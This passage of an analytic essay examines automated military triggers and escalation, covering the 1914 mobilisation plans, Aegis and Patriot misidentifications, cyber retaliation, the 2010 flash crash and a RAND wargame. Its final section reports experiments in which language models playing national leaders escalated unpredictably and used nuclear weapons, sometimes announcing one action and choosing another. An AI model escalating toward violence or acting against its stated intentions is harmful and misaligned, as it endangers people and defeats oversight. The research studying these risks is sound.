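The same ambiguity affects missiles on the ground. A country that destroys DF-26 launchers to stop conventional attacks on its bases also destroys part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders might conclude that this was the purpose.

Advance notice can help prevent a launch from being misread. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, though this one did not. Russia had warned the United States shortly beforehand through a channel the two countries keep for reducing nuclear risks. American officials then had to decide whether to believe the message, a judgment that could not be left to sensors.

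### Why intent is hard to write into a trigger

A trigger has to be something a person or machine can check, such as a missile's course, a lost radar or an explosion. Intent cannot be checked this way, so designers have to rely on visible signs instead. But quite different intentions can produce the same signs.

| Event | What people correctly detected | What they needed to know | What answered the question |
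|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | A missile had brought down an American plane | Whether Khrushchev had ordered it | Soviet documents and officers' accounts, years later |
| Able Archer, 1983 | NATO was practising nuclear orders | Whether a real attack would follow | The exercise ended |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A large rocket was climbing near Russia | Whether it was a weapon, and whether more would follow | It flew away from Russia, and no others appeared |
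| Indian missile, 2022 | A missile had crossed the border | Whether India had meant to fire it | It crashed alone, and India later explained |

In three of the four cases, waiting answered the most urgent question. An automatic system exists largely to avoid waiting.

Designers could try to add the missing fact as another condition, such as proof that the enemy's leader ordered the attack. In 1962 no American sensor could have found such proof, because Khrushchev gave no order and received the defence ministry's report 16 hours after the shootdown. A system that required this proof would almost never respond, even to a real attack. Without the requirement, the system would treat an act by two generals as Soviet policy.

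A modern AI system could read diplomatic messages, exercise schedules and notices of rocket launches as well as radar tracks, and it might have connected Norway's letter with the rocket within seconds. That would be an improvement, but an enemy planning an attack would also send reassuring messages and announce exercises, so the system would have to judge whether they were sincere. The Arms Control Association warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out assault. This problem is harder than the earlier one of matching an attack to the closest stored scenario, because two events can match in every measurement and still have opposite purposes.

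### The argument for publishing triggers

Secrecy causes some misunderstandings, and governments could prevent those by announcing in advance what they will treat as an attack. An opponent who knows that a radar is part of a nuclear warning system can avoid attacking it. The 2018 US *Nuclear Posture Review* did something like this by listing attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

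The Cuban crisis partly supports the argument. When Kennedy approved the U-2 plan, he decided that the government would announce continued flights but "won't say what our action will be". Grechko therefore did not know that shooting down a plane could bring an air strike within hours, and he might have held back if he had known. But he disregarded his own commander's order not to fire, so an American warning might not have stopped him either.

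Publishing the plan would also have made it harder for Kennedy to wait. If a government announces that it will strike a site for every plane it loses and then doesn't, it looks weak and its next threat is less believable. On 27 October McNamara was already worried about looking weak to Khrushchev. Because the exact response was secret, Kennedy could drop it without anyone outside the government knowing.

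A public trigger works best against a deliberate act by a leader who has read it and controls the forces involved, so it could not have prevented India's accident. It also has to be precise, but governments often prefer vague wording because it keeps an enemy cautious. If Russia had named Armavir as a site whose loss would bring a nuclear response, it would have had to choose in May 2024 between starting a nuclear war and admitting that the threat was empty.

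A government can instead announce which actions it will respond to without saying how. By the afternoon of 27 October, the Pentagon had announced that any interference with the flights would "meet counteraction", but did not specify what kind. Where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, the most useful announcement may be which radars and command posts serve nuclear forces. But a country could abuse this by declaring an ordinary air-defence radar nuclear to protect it, and the announcement would help an enemy planning a first strike choose its targets.

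## Conventional weapons and plans that respond by rule

No country has carried out a nuclear response option, so nobody has seen how one performs. Conventional forces have acted on prepared plans and preset rules many times, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the mistakes almost second by second.

### The mobilisation plans of 1914

Mobilising an army in 1914 meant calling up reservists, arming them and taking them to the frontier by train. General staffs spent years on the timetables, because thousands of trains had to share the same lines. Once mobilised, most armies could wait at the frontier, but the German plan had no such pause.

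Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France first by attacking through Belgium. Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* explains that the plan allowed six weeks for this, about as long as Russia was expected to need to assemble its troops. Each day that Germany waited after Russia began mobilising used up part of the six weeks. Russian mobilisation would therefore trigger a German attack on France, whatever France was doing. German troops also had to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, before most of the army was in place, so Germany could not mobilise and then negotiate.

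Russia had a similar problem in 1914. Tsar Nicholas II wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals had no workable plan for that and warned that improvising one would disrupt any general mobilisation that followed. He ordered general mobilisation on 30 July.

The Kaiser's mobilization order of 1 August 1914 was two sentences long. It told the German forces to make ready for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and set 2 August as the first day of mobilization (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, 1914). The order could be short, like a modern nuclear launch order, because the staff had already decided everything else.

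That same day, the German ambassador in London reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. The British foreign secretary had made no such offer, according to HistoryNet, but the Kaiser was delighted. He called back General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, and told him, "We simply march the whole of our army to the east!"

Moltke refused. He later wrote that he had told the Kaiser nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the troops would arrive in the east as a disorderly crowd without supplies. In 1913, his staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment. The two men agreed that the army would assemble in the west as planned and perhaps move east afterwards. The Kaiser also halted the division about to seize Luxembourg's railways, though a small unit had already crossed the border and had to be called back. Late that night,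 London made clear that there was no offer, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

Moltke may have been wrong about the trains. After the war General Hermann von Staab, who had worked on the army's railway planning, published a book arguing that the railways could have taken much of the army east. If Staab was right, the Kaiser gave way to Moltke's mistaken opinion of what the plan allowed, which he had no way to check.

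### How far the timetables caused the war

The National Interest's *The Great War* contrasts two long-standing explanations of the First World War. One, which Barbara Tuchman made popular in *The Guns of August*, treats the war as an accident caused partly by inflexible timetables. The other, associated with the German historian Fritz Fischer, holds Germany's leaders mainly responsible. There are also positions in between. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare list three versions of the case against Germany alone, and two of them still describe the war as inadvertent.

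Van Evera (1984), a political scientist, blamed Europeans' growing but mistaken belief that attackers would win quickly. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage. If he is right, the timetables were rigid because the people who wrote them thought any delay would be fatal.

Decisions made in the last days of the crisis suggest that leaders were not simply bound by the timetables. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (1914-1918-online) notes that governments gave up the military advantage of a sudden strike for political reasons. The French president kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border to avoid an accidental clash that could make France look like the aggressor. Russia's mobilisation allowed German leaders to present the war at home as defensive. Moltke was also doing more than following a schedule when he pressed the chancellor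 to act on 29 July, by which time he already regarded a war on two fronts as inevitable (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*).

Disinterested historians still disagree on the question after a century, which a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF described as discouraging. The plans probably had less influence on whether Germany fought than on which war it fought. The only German plan ready for use began in the west, so a quarrel over Serbia led to an invasion of Belgium, which brought Britain into the war.

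### How an air-defence system applies a rule

Moltke's staff needed years to write a plan and days to carry it out. An air-defence system completes a similar sequence in seconds:

1. Radar detects an object and tracks its position, height, speed and course.
2. The system tries to classify the object. It compares the track with stored descriptions and sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.
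3. It compares the result with criteria that people set beforehand.
4. If the object meets the criteria, the system recommends an engagement or fires.

The US Navy's Aegis system, used on cruisers and destroyers, covers the whole sequence "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Operators control it with "doctrine statements", which *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes as automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A doctrine statement is therefore a trigger, though many only label a track or sound an alert. One active on a cruiser in 1988 labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they were at least 30 miles away and flying at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots.

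Aegis can also fire automatically if its commander allows it. *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a setting in which tracking and engagement may be automatic "at command discretion", although operators must still take some steps before any weapon can fire. Many ships also carry Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that is the last defence against cruise missiles. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another training text, describes its automatic and manual modes.

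The Army's truck-mounted Patriot missile system has separate settings for engagement and identification. According to a field manual from the U.S. Army (2016), engagement can be automatic or semiautomatic, and identification can be automatic or manual. A crew can therefore let the computer identify an object and keep the decision to fire for itself. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that in semiautomatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

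In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost any incoming object Safeguard detected in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where Hawley thought its rules were too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous tracks.

### Iran Air 655

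On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, not the ship's Aegis combat system, decided to fire, and the data on the ship's screens were correct.

American warships escorted tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an opponent to shoot first. When Iran Air Flight 655 took off, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the next seven minutes.

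| Time (GMT) | What the radar recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Began to track it |
| 06:50 | 40 miles | Identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | About 15 miles, still climbing | An operator began to report that it was descending |
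| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit it |

The mistaken identification began with a transponder signal of a type that Iranian fighters used. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The operator had pointed his query at the airfield, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The airliner was sending an ordinary civilian code throughout. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for the airliner in the published flight schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

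The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, since the operator's console showed the aircraft climbing. Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that he was so sure he was watching an attack that his mind rejected information that contradicted this. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. The officer advising the captain on air defence could have read it from a small console but relied on his colleagues instead, testifying, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

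Senior officers disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was low enough to launch an attack even if it was climbing.

Crowe's argument suggests that the failure lay in a rule from the regional command, which had ordered its ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe reasoned that even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, the airliner would have kept a hostile label and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and under the rule each was a suspected attacker until something proved otherwise. An aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings was poor evidence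 of hostility, because the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the Americans were calling. Crist had the rule corrected. He and Crowe both judged that the captain had acted reasonably on what he had been told.

Aegis's own labelling rule would not have applied to the airliner, which was flying at about 380 knots, because the rule covered only speeds of 1,150 knots and above. But if someone had programmed the regional command's order into Aegis and linked it to the missiles, the ship would have fired automatically on the climbing airliner, without any human mistake.

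### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement.

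The fault lay largely in the computer's criteria. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were very broad, and an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the aircraft would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited, since its flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery was also working almost alone, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery had no codes loaded for a simpler type of IFF used by all allied aircraft.

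Commanders then tried to add a human check. Hawley reports that batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

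| | What the machine did | What the crew did | Which rule failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Misidentified it, misreported its height and fired | All aircraft from Iran were presumed hostile |
| Tornado | Classified it as a missile | Trusted the classification and fired | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad |
| F/A-18 | Reported a missile that did not exist, then fired | Made the launchers ready without meaning to fire | Readiness was enough to launch in automatic mode |

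Patriot was nevertheless very successful against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and that none of the missiles caused any damage. Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft in some 41,000 sorties flown in the same month, an error rate of about one in 20,000. Those two shots still made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements because allied sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, just as most attack warnings are false because real attacks are rare.

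The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews were not facing. It wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

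After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since there is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the new rule would have weakened missile defence. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017. By then the Army had taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considered their training too short and doubted that people can reliably supervise a machine that is nearly always right.

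### Misidentification in recent wars

Air-defence crews have continued to make similar mistakes. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guard unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had not realigned their launcher with north after moving it, so the departing airliner appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the required permission. The rule requiring permission was sound, but it depended on a communication link that did not work.

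In December 2024 an Azerbaijani airliner crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Putin acknowledged the following October that Russian missiles fired at Ukrainian drones had exploded close to it. Three days before the crash, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking returning aircraft for cruise missiles. Both airmen survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, faulted the captain's decision and problems with the ship's identification and data-sharing systems. *Gettysburg* had a far more modern version of Aegis than *Vincennes*, but people still had to combine its data with what they knew about friendly flights, and they had been expecting an attack.

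### Who may fire in current missile defence

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It waives the special review that other autonomous weapons need for operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. American policy therefore accepts automatic fire for local defence if a person can stop it.

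Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would be much harder to supervise. The order calls for interceptors in space that can destroy a missile in its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning. It does not specify who or what would authorise a shot.

A person would have little time to decide whether to intercept a missile while its engine is burning. If the missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it, 35 seconds remain for the decision. These figures are illustrative. A president could not join a conference call in that time, so either a duty officer would have permission in advance to fire, or the system would fire unless somebody intervened.

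A mistake by a boost-phase interceptor would also have worse consequences than one by Patriot. In its first minute or two, a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew can look much like a long-range missile. The interceptor would have to hit its target over or near the country that launched it, so an error could destroy another nuclear power's spacecraft or test missile. Waiting to intercept a warhead until it approaches the United States allows more time and provides better evidence of where it is going.

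The order also asks for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch". That means acting against missiles on the ground, possibly by cyberattack or by a strike that threatens an opponent's nuclear forces. A rule authorising such a strike would be a response option of the kind Kennedy approved for Cuba, even if it belonged to a defensive programme.

### Automatic retaliation in cyberspace

Computers routinely block cyberattacks without human approval. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told James Bamford of *Wired* about a programme called MonsterMind. Snowden said that it would recognise the start of a foreign cyberattack from patterns in internet traffic, block it and also fire back automatically. The agency declined to comment, and the account rests on Snowden's word, so it is unclear whether anybody built the automatic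 counterattack.

Snowden objected that attackers disguise where they are. He warned that someone in China could route an attack through Russia, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. Radar can trace a missile back to its launcher, but internet traffic shows only the last computer it passed through. Attackers usually work through computers and other devices they have hijacked without the owners' knowledge. In 2016, for example, attackers used a network of hijacked home cameras and routers to make many popular American websites unreachable. An automated system that struck back at the source of that traffic would have hit households in many countries.

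Political circumstances can make misleading evidence about the source of a cyberattack convincing. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the attack within weeks to two California teenagers and a young Israeli who had helped them. An automatic counterattack would have struck computers in a friendly country, or in Iraq if the system's designers had programmed it to take the crisis into account.

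Even a counterattack on the right computers can do unexpected damage. Malicious software can spread from one network to another, and a military network may also serve a country's nuclear forces. Defenders have little reason to automate counterattacks, given these risks. Blocking the traffic stops the attack, and they can respond just as effectively a few days later, once investigators know who was responsible.

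### When a defensive rule is safe enough

The threshold given earlier for acting on an alarm, *F* / (*F* + *D*), also applies to these weapons. *F* is again the loss from a mistaken shot, and *D* is the extra loss from waiting when the threat is real. The values below are invented.

| Automatic action | *F* | *D* | How sure the system should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at an object about to hit it, far from other traffic | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
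| A ship fires a long-range missile at an aircraft in an airline corridor | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A country strikes the base from which an attack seemed to come | 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

A ship's automatic gun can act on weak evidence because it has a short range, usually destroys only an incoming missile and would fire too late if it waited for a person to decide. An automatic retaliatory strike on a base gains little from speed, since the base will still be there in an hour, and a mistake kills people on another country's territory. The same radar and software could support both. We can therefore infer very little about the safety of automatic retaliation from the decades in which automatic guns have protected ships.

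A weapon's surroundings can matter as much as the weapon itself. Patriot's automatic mode would be far easier to justify under heavy missile attack in a sky empty of friendly aircraft than among 41,000 friendly flights. A rule that is reasonable in one place becomes dangerous if nobody changes it when the unit moves or when many airliners enter the war zone.

An operator must also be able to stop the system in practice. When *Vincennes* fired on the airliner, one of its Phalanx guns was in automatic mode but set to "hold fire", so it could track targets but not shoot. This is a good arrangement because the gun does not fire if the crew is confused or distracted. Patriot's operators could destroy an interceptor in flight. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer who had not stopped the one that hit the F/A-18, but he had not meant to launch it and had only seconds to realise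 what his order had done.

A short-range weapon that does limited damage can still start a wider war, because the other side's response depends on how it interprets the damage. Iran's government said that the United States had shot down Flight 655 deliberately. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iranian leaders to accept a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later, because they feared that the United States was entering the war. A less exhausted country might have drawn the same conclusion and attacked American ships.

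## How two response systems can drive each other upward

An opponent has response plans too, so one government's reply to an event can trigger the other's. Two such systems can turn a small incident into a large war even if both work as designed. Fear can have the same effect before anyone has fired, since each side may prepare for war mainly because it sees the other preparing.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

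In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may expect the householder to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can foresee this, which gives him a new reason to shoot.

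Schelling called the result a "multiplier", and an example with invented figures shows how it could work. Two governments each start out believing there is a 2 percent chance that the other wants war. Each percentage point of fear on one side adds half a point to the chance that it will strike first to protect itself. Each government therefore adds one point to its estimate for the other's fear, making 3 percent, then another half point because the other has made the same adjustment, and so on. The total settles at 4 percent. If each point of fear added 0.9 of a point instead, the total would settle at 20 percent, ten times the starting level.

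Clear-headed governments could avoid this escalation. Suppose that, given the losses on each side, striking first makes sense only if an attack is at least 60 percent likely. If each government puts the chance of an attack at 2 percent, neither has a reason to strike. Each can work out that the other has no reason to strike either, so neither needs to raise its estimate to account for the other's fear.

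But governments can also take smaller steps, which make sense at much lower levels of fear. They can move missile launchers out of their garrisons, put bombers on alert, give commanders advance permission to fire or switch a response system to automatic mode. A frightened government might take any of these steps, but so would one about to attack. Each step is therefore some evidence of a coming attack, which gives the opponent good reason to prepare in turn.

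Automatic mode also gives even an opponent that understands the other side's intentions perfectly more to fear, because the machine might fire by mistake.

Schelling's remedy, which he also recommended in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, was a force that could survive an attack. If neither side can gain much by striking first, neither has much reason to fear that the other will.

### One side's response as the other's trigger

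In the following hypothetical sequence, countries A and B have each approved, in peacetime, a set of responses. An air-defence crew makes one mistake at the start, but after that every sensor is accurate and every crew follows its orders.

| Step | What happens | The rule it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A's air defences shoot down B's patrol aircraft by mistake | B: if an enemy battery shoots down an aircraft, destroy the battery |
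| 1 | B destroys the battery | A: if an enemy strikes the homeland, destroy the base the strike came from |
| 2 | A destroys the airbase | B: if an enemy hits a base that also serves nuclear forces, disperse the nuclear missile launchers |
| 3 | B disperses its launchers | A: if an enemy disperses nuclear launchers during fighting, attack them with conventional missiles |
| 4 | A attacks B's nuclear launchers | B: whatever its leaders have planned for an attack on their nuclear forces |

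Most of these rules are easy to justify individually. B's first rule resembles the plan Kennedy approved for Cuba, and its second protects its ability to retaliate. The danger comes from the combination of A's and B's rules, which nobody designed. Because both sets of rules are secret, each side's planners know only their own. Engineers can test each system separately, but they cannot test the two together before a crisis.

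People can think several steps ahead, as McNamara did during the Cuban missile crisis. An automatic trigger responds only to the event it detects, unless its designers also program it to predict the opponent's reply. To do that, they would have to guess the opponent's response rules, which the opponent has good reason to hide.

### A simple model of the chain

Let *g* be the chance that one response sets off the next. If *g* is the same at every step and the steps are independent, a false start leads to *n* further steps with probability *gⁿ*. For the four steps above, that probability is about 6 percent when *g* is 0.5 and about 66 percent when *g* is 0.9.

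The model is only an illustration, but it helps compare two remedies. Better sensors reduce the number of false starts, while a pause before each response lowers *g* by giving people a chance to stop.

| Change | False starts | *g* | Expected number that climb four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Slightly better sensors | 9 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| A short pause before each response | 10 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
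| A longer pause before each response | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The sensors would have to eliminate about nine in ten false starts to do as well as the longer pause. The pause has such a large effect because it works at all four steps, whereas the sensors in this example help only at the beginning. A short pause at only one step would lower the expected number to 5.8, about the same as the slightly better sensors.

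A pause lowers *g* only if someone uses the time, for example to check what happened or call the other government. A machine that waits ten minutes and then fires does not lower *g* by waiting.

The model leaves out a great deal. In practice, *g* would change from step to step. It might rise as people became frightened and sensors were lost, or fall sharply when the next step meant using nuclear weapons. If *g* were 0.9 for three steps and 0.1 for the last, only about 7 percent of false starts would go through all four steps, so a single step at which people nearly always stop greatly reduces the chance of full escalation.

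Crises also differ in *g*. If it is 0.9 in half of them and 0.1 in the other half, the overall chance of climbing four steps is about 33 percent, almost all of it from the dangerous half. Planners who used the average *g* of 0.5 would badly underestimate this chance, at 6 percent.

The model also assumes that neither side skips a step, backs down or avoids firing first for fear of what might follow. Nobody has measured *g* for any pair of countries.

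### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what is known as the flash crash. The staffs of two American market regulators investigated and were able to time the reactions between automatic systems to the second. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their findings.

The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. A mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

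| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program began to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, began selling the contracts they had bought, and the price fell about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold; the price fell another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading |
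| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price steadied, then began to rise |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finished selling |

The fund's program and the traders' computers had formed a loop. As the traders passed contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. High volume usually suggests that a market can absorb a large sale, but here the machines were producing much of that volume themselves. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time.

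The pause lasted five seconds. The fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes while prices were rising. The pause therefore interrupted the reactions to the original cause of the selling and gave buyers time to return, but it did not remove that cause. A lower *g* works the same way in the model. One case cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

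Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms that normally buy and sell individual shares had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far. Many then left the market or offered to buy less, so some shares had almost no buyers, and a few traded for a penny. These firms stopped separately while other people's orders kept arriving, whereas the exchange had paused everyone in the E-Mini market together. In June regulators approved a common rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

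The fund's program was not the only cause. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, found "no one culprit" and noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. An enemy could likewise try to set off a military system with false signals.

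War differs from a stock market in ways that make the comparison less reassuring:

- An exchange has authority over all its traders and can stop them at once. No one has that authority over two countries at war.
- Traders lose little in a five-second pause. A government that waits may lose its missiles or its leaders.
- Falling prices attract buyers looking for a bargain, which helps to end a crash. Destroying an enemy's bases does not make the enemy more willing to stop.
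- That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. Nobody can cancel a missile strike.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame to explore whether a conflict between automated forces could escalate in a similar way. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong summarised the question in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020): "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?"

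An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research group, gives the course of play:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision system, but the carrier was old-fashioned enough to manage without it.
2. The United States and Japan held a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully automatic. China only watched.
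3. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.
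6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

The submarine's crew were the first people to die. "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature," Wong recalled. China may have seen its earlier attacks as low-risk because the ship and aircraft it destroyed were unmanned. But those attacks led the United States and Japan to sink a crewed submarine, so the initial lack of casualties may have made later deaths more likely.

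RAND concluded that the mixture of people and machines affected the risk of escalation. The American and Japanese players mostly left decisions to people and exposed machines to attack, which RAND thought was less likely to lead to escalation. The Chinese side left more decisions to AI, which confused its opponents, and had more people in the line of fire, so its losses gave it a stronger reason to retaliate. But the American and Japanese arrangement had the drawback of letting China decide when the conflict would escalate.

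RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The published sequence of moves supports this finding less clearly than it supports the point about confusion, because the blockade was slow but confusing, and the American and Japanese players themselves decided to sink the submarine.

This was a single game about a conventional war, and different players might have acted differently. The autonomous weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what people in 2020 expected such machines to do. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games. The game is useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, but it cannot show how often they would occur.

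### Language models as crisis leaders

Researchers can now have a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the part of a national leader. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues, put copies of the same model in charge of eight invented countries. All five models they tested, now long out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

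In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

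Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model made a nuclear threat or went further, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing its choice with a more violent one. The game reported the accident only to the model whose choice it had replaced.

| Share of each model's 14 games in which it reached this level | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
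|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. That figure may slightly overstate nuclear use. Payne ranked a threat against cities above a tactical strike, so a model that only made such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon.

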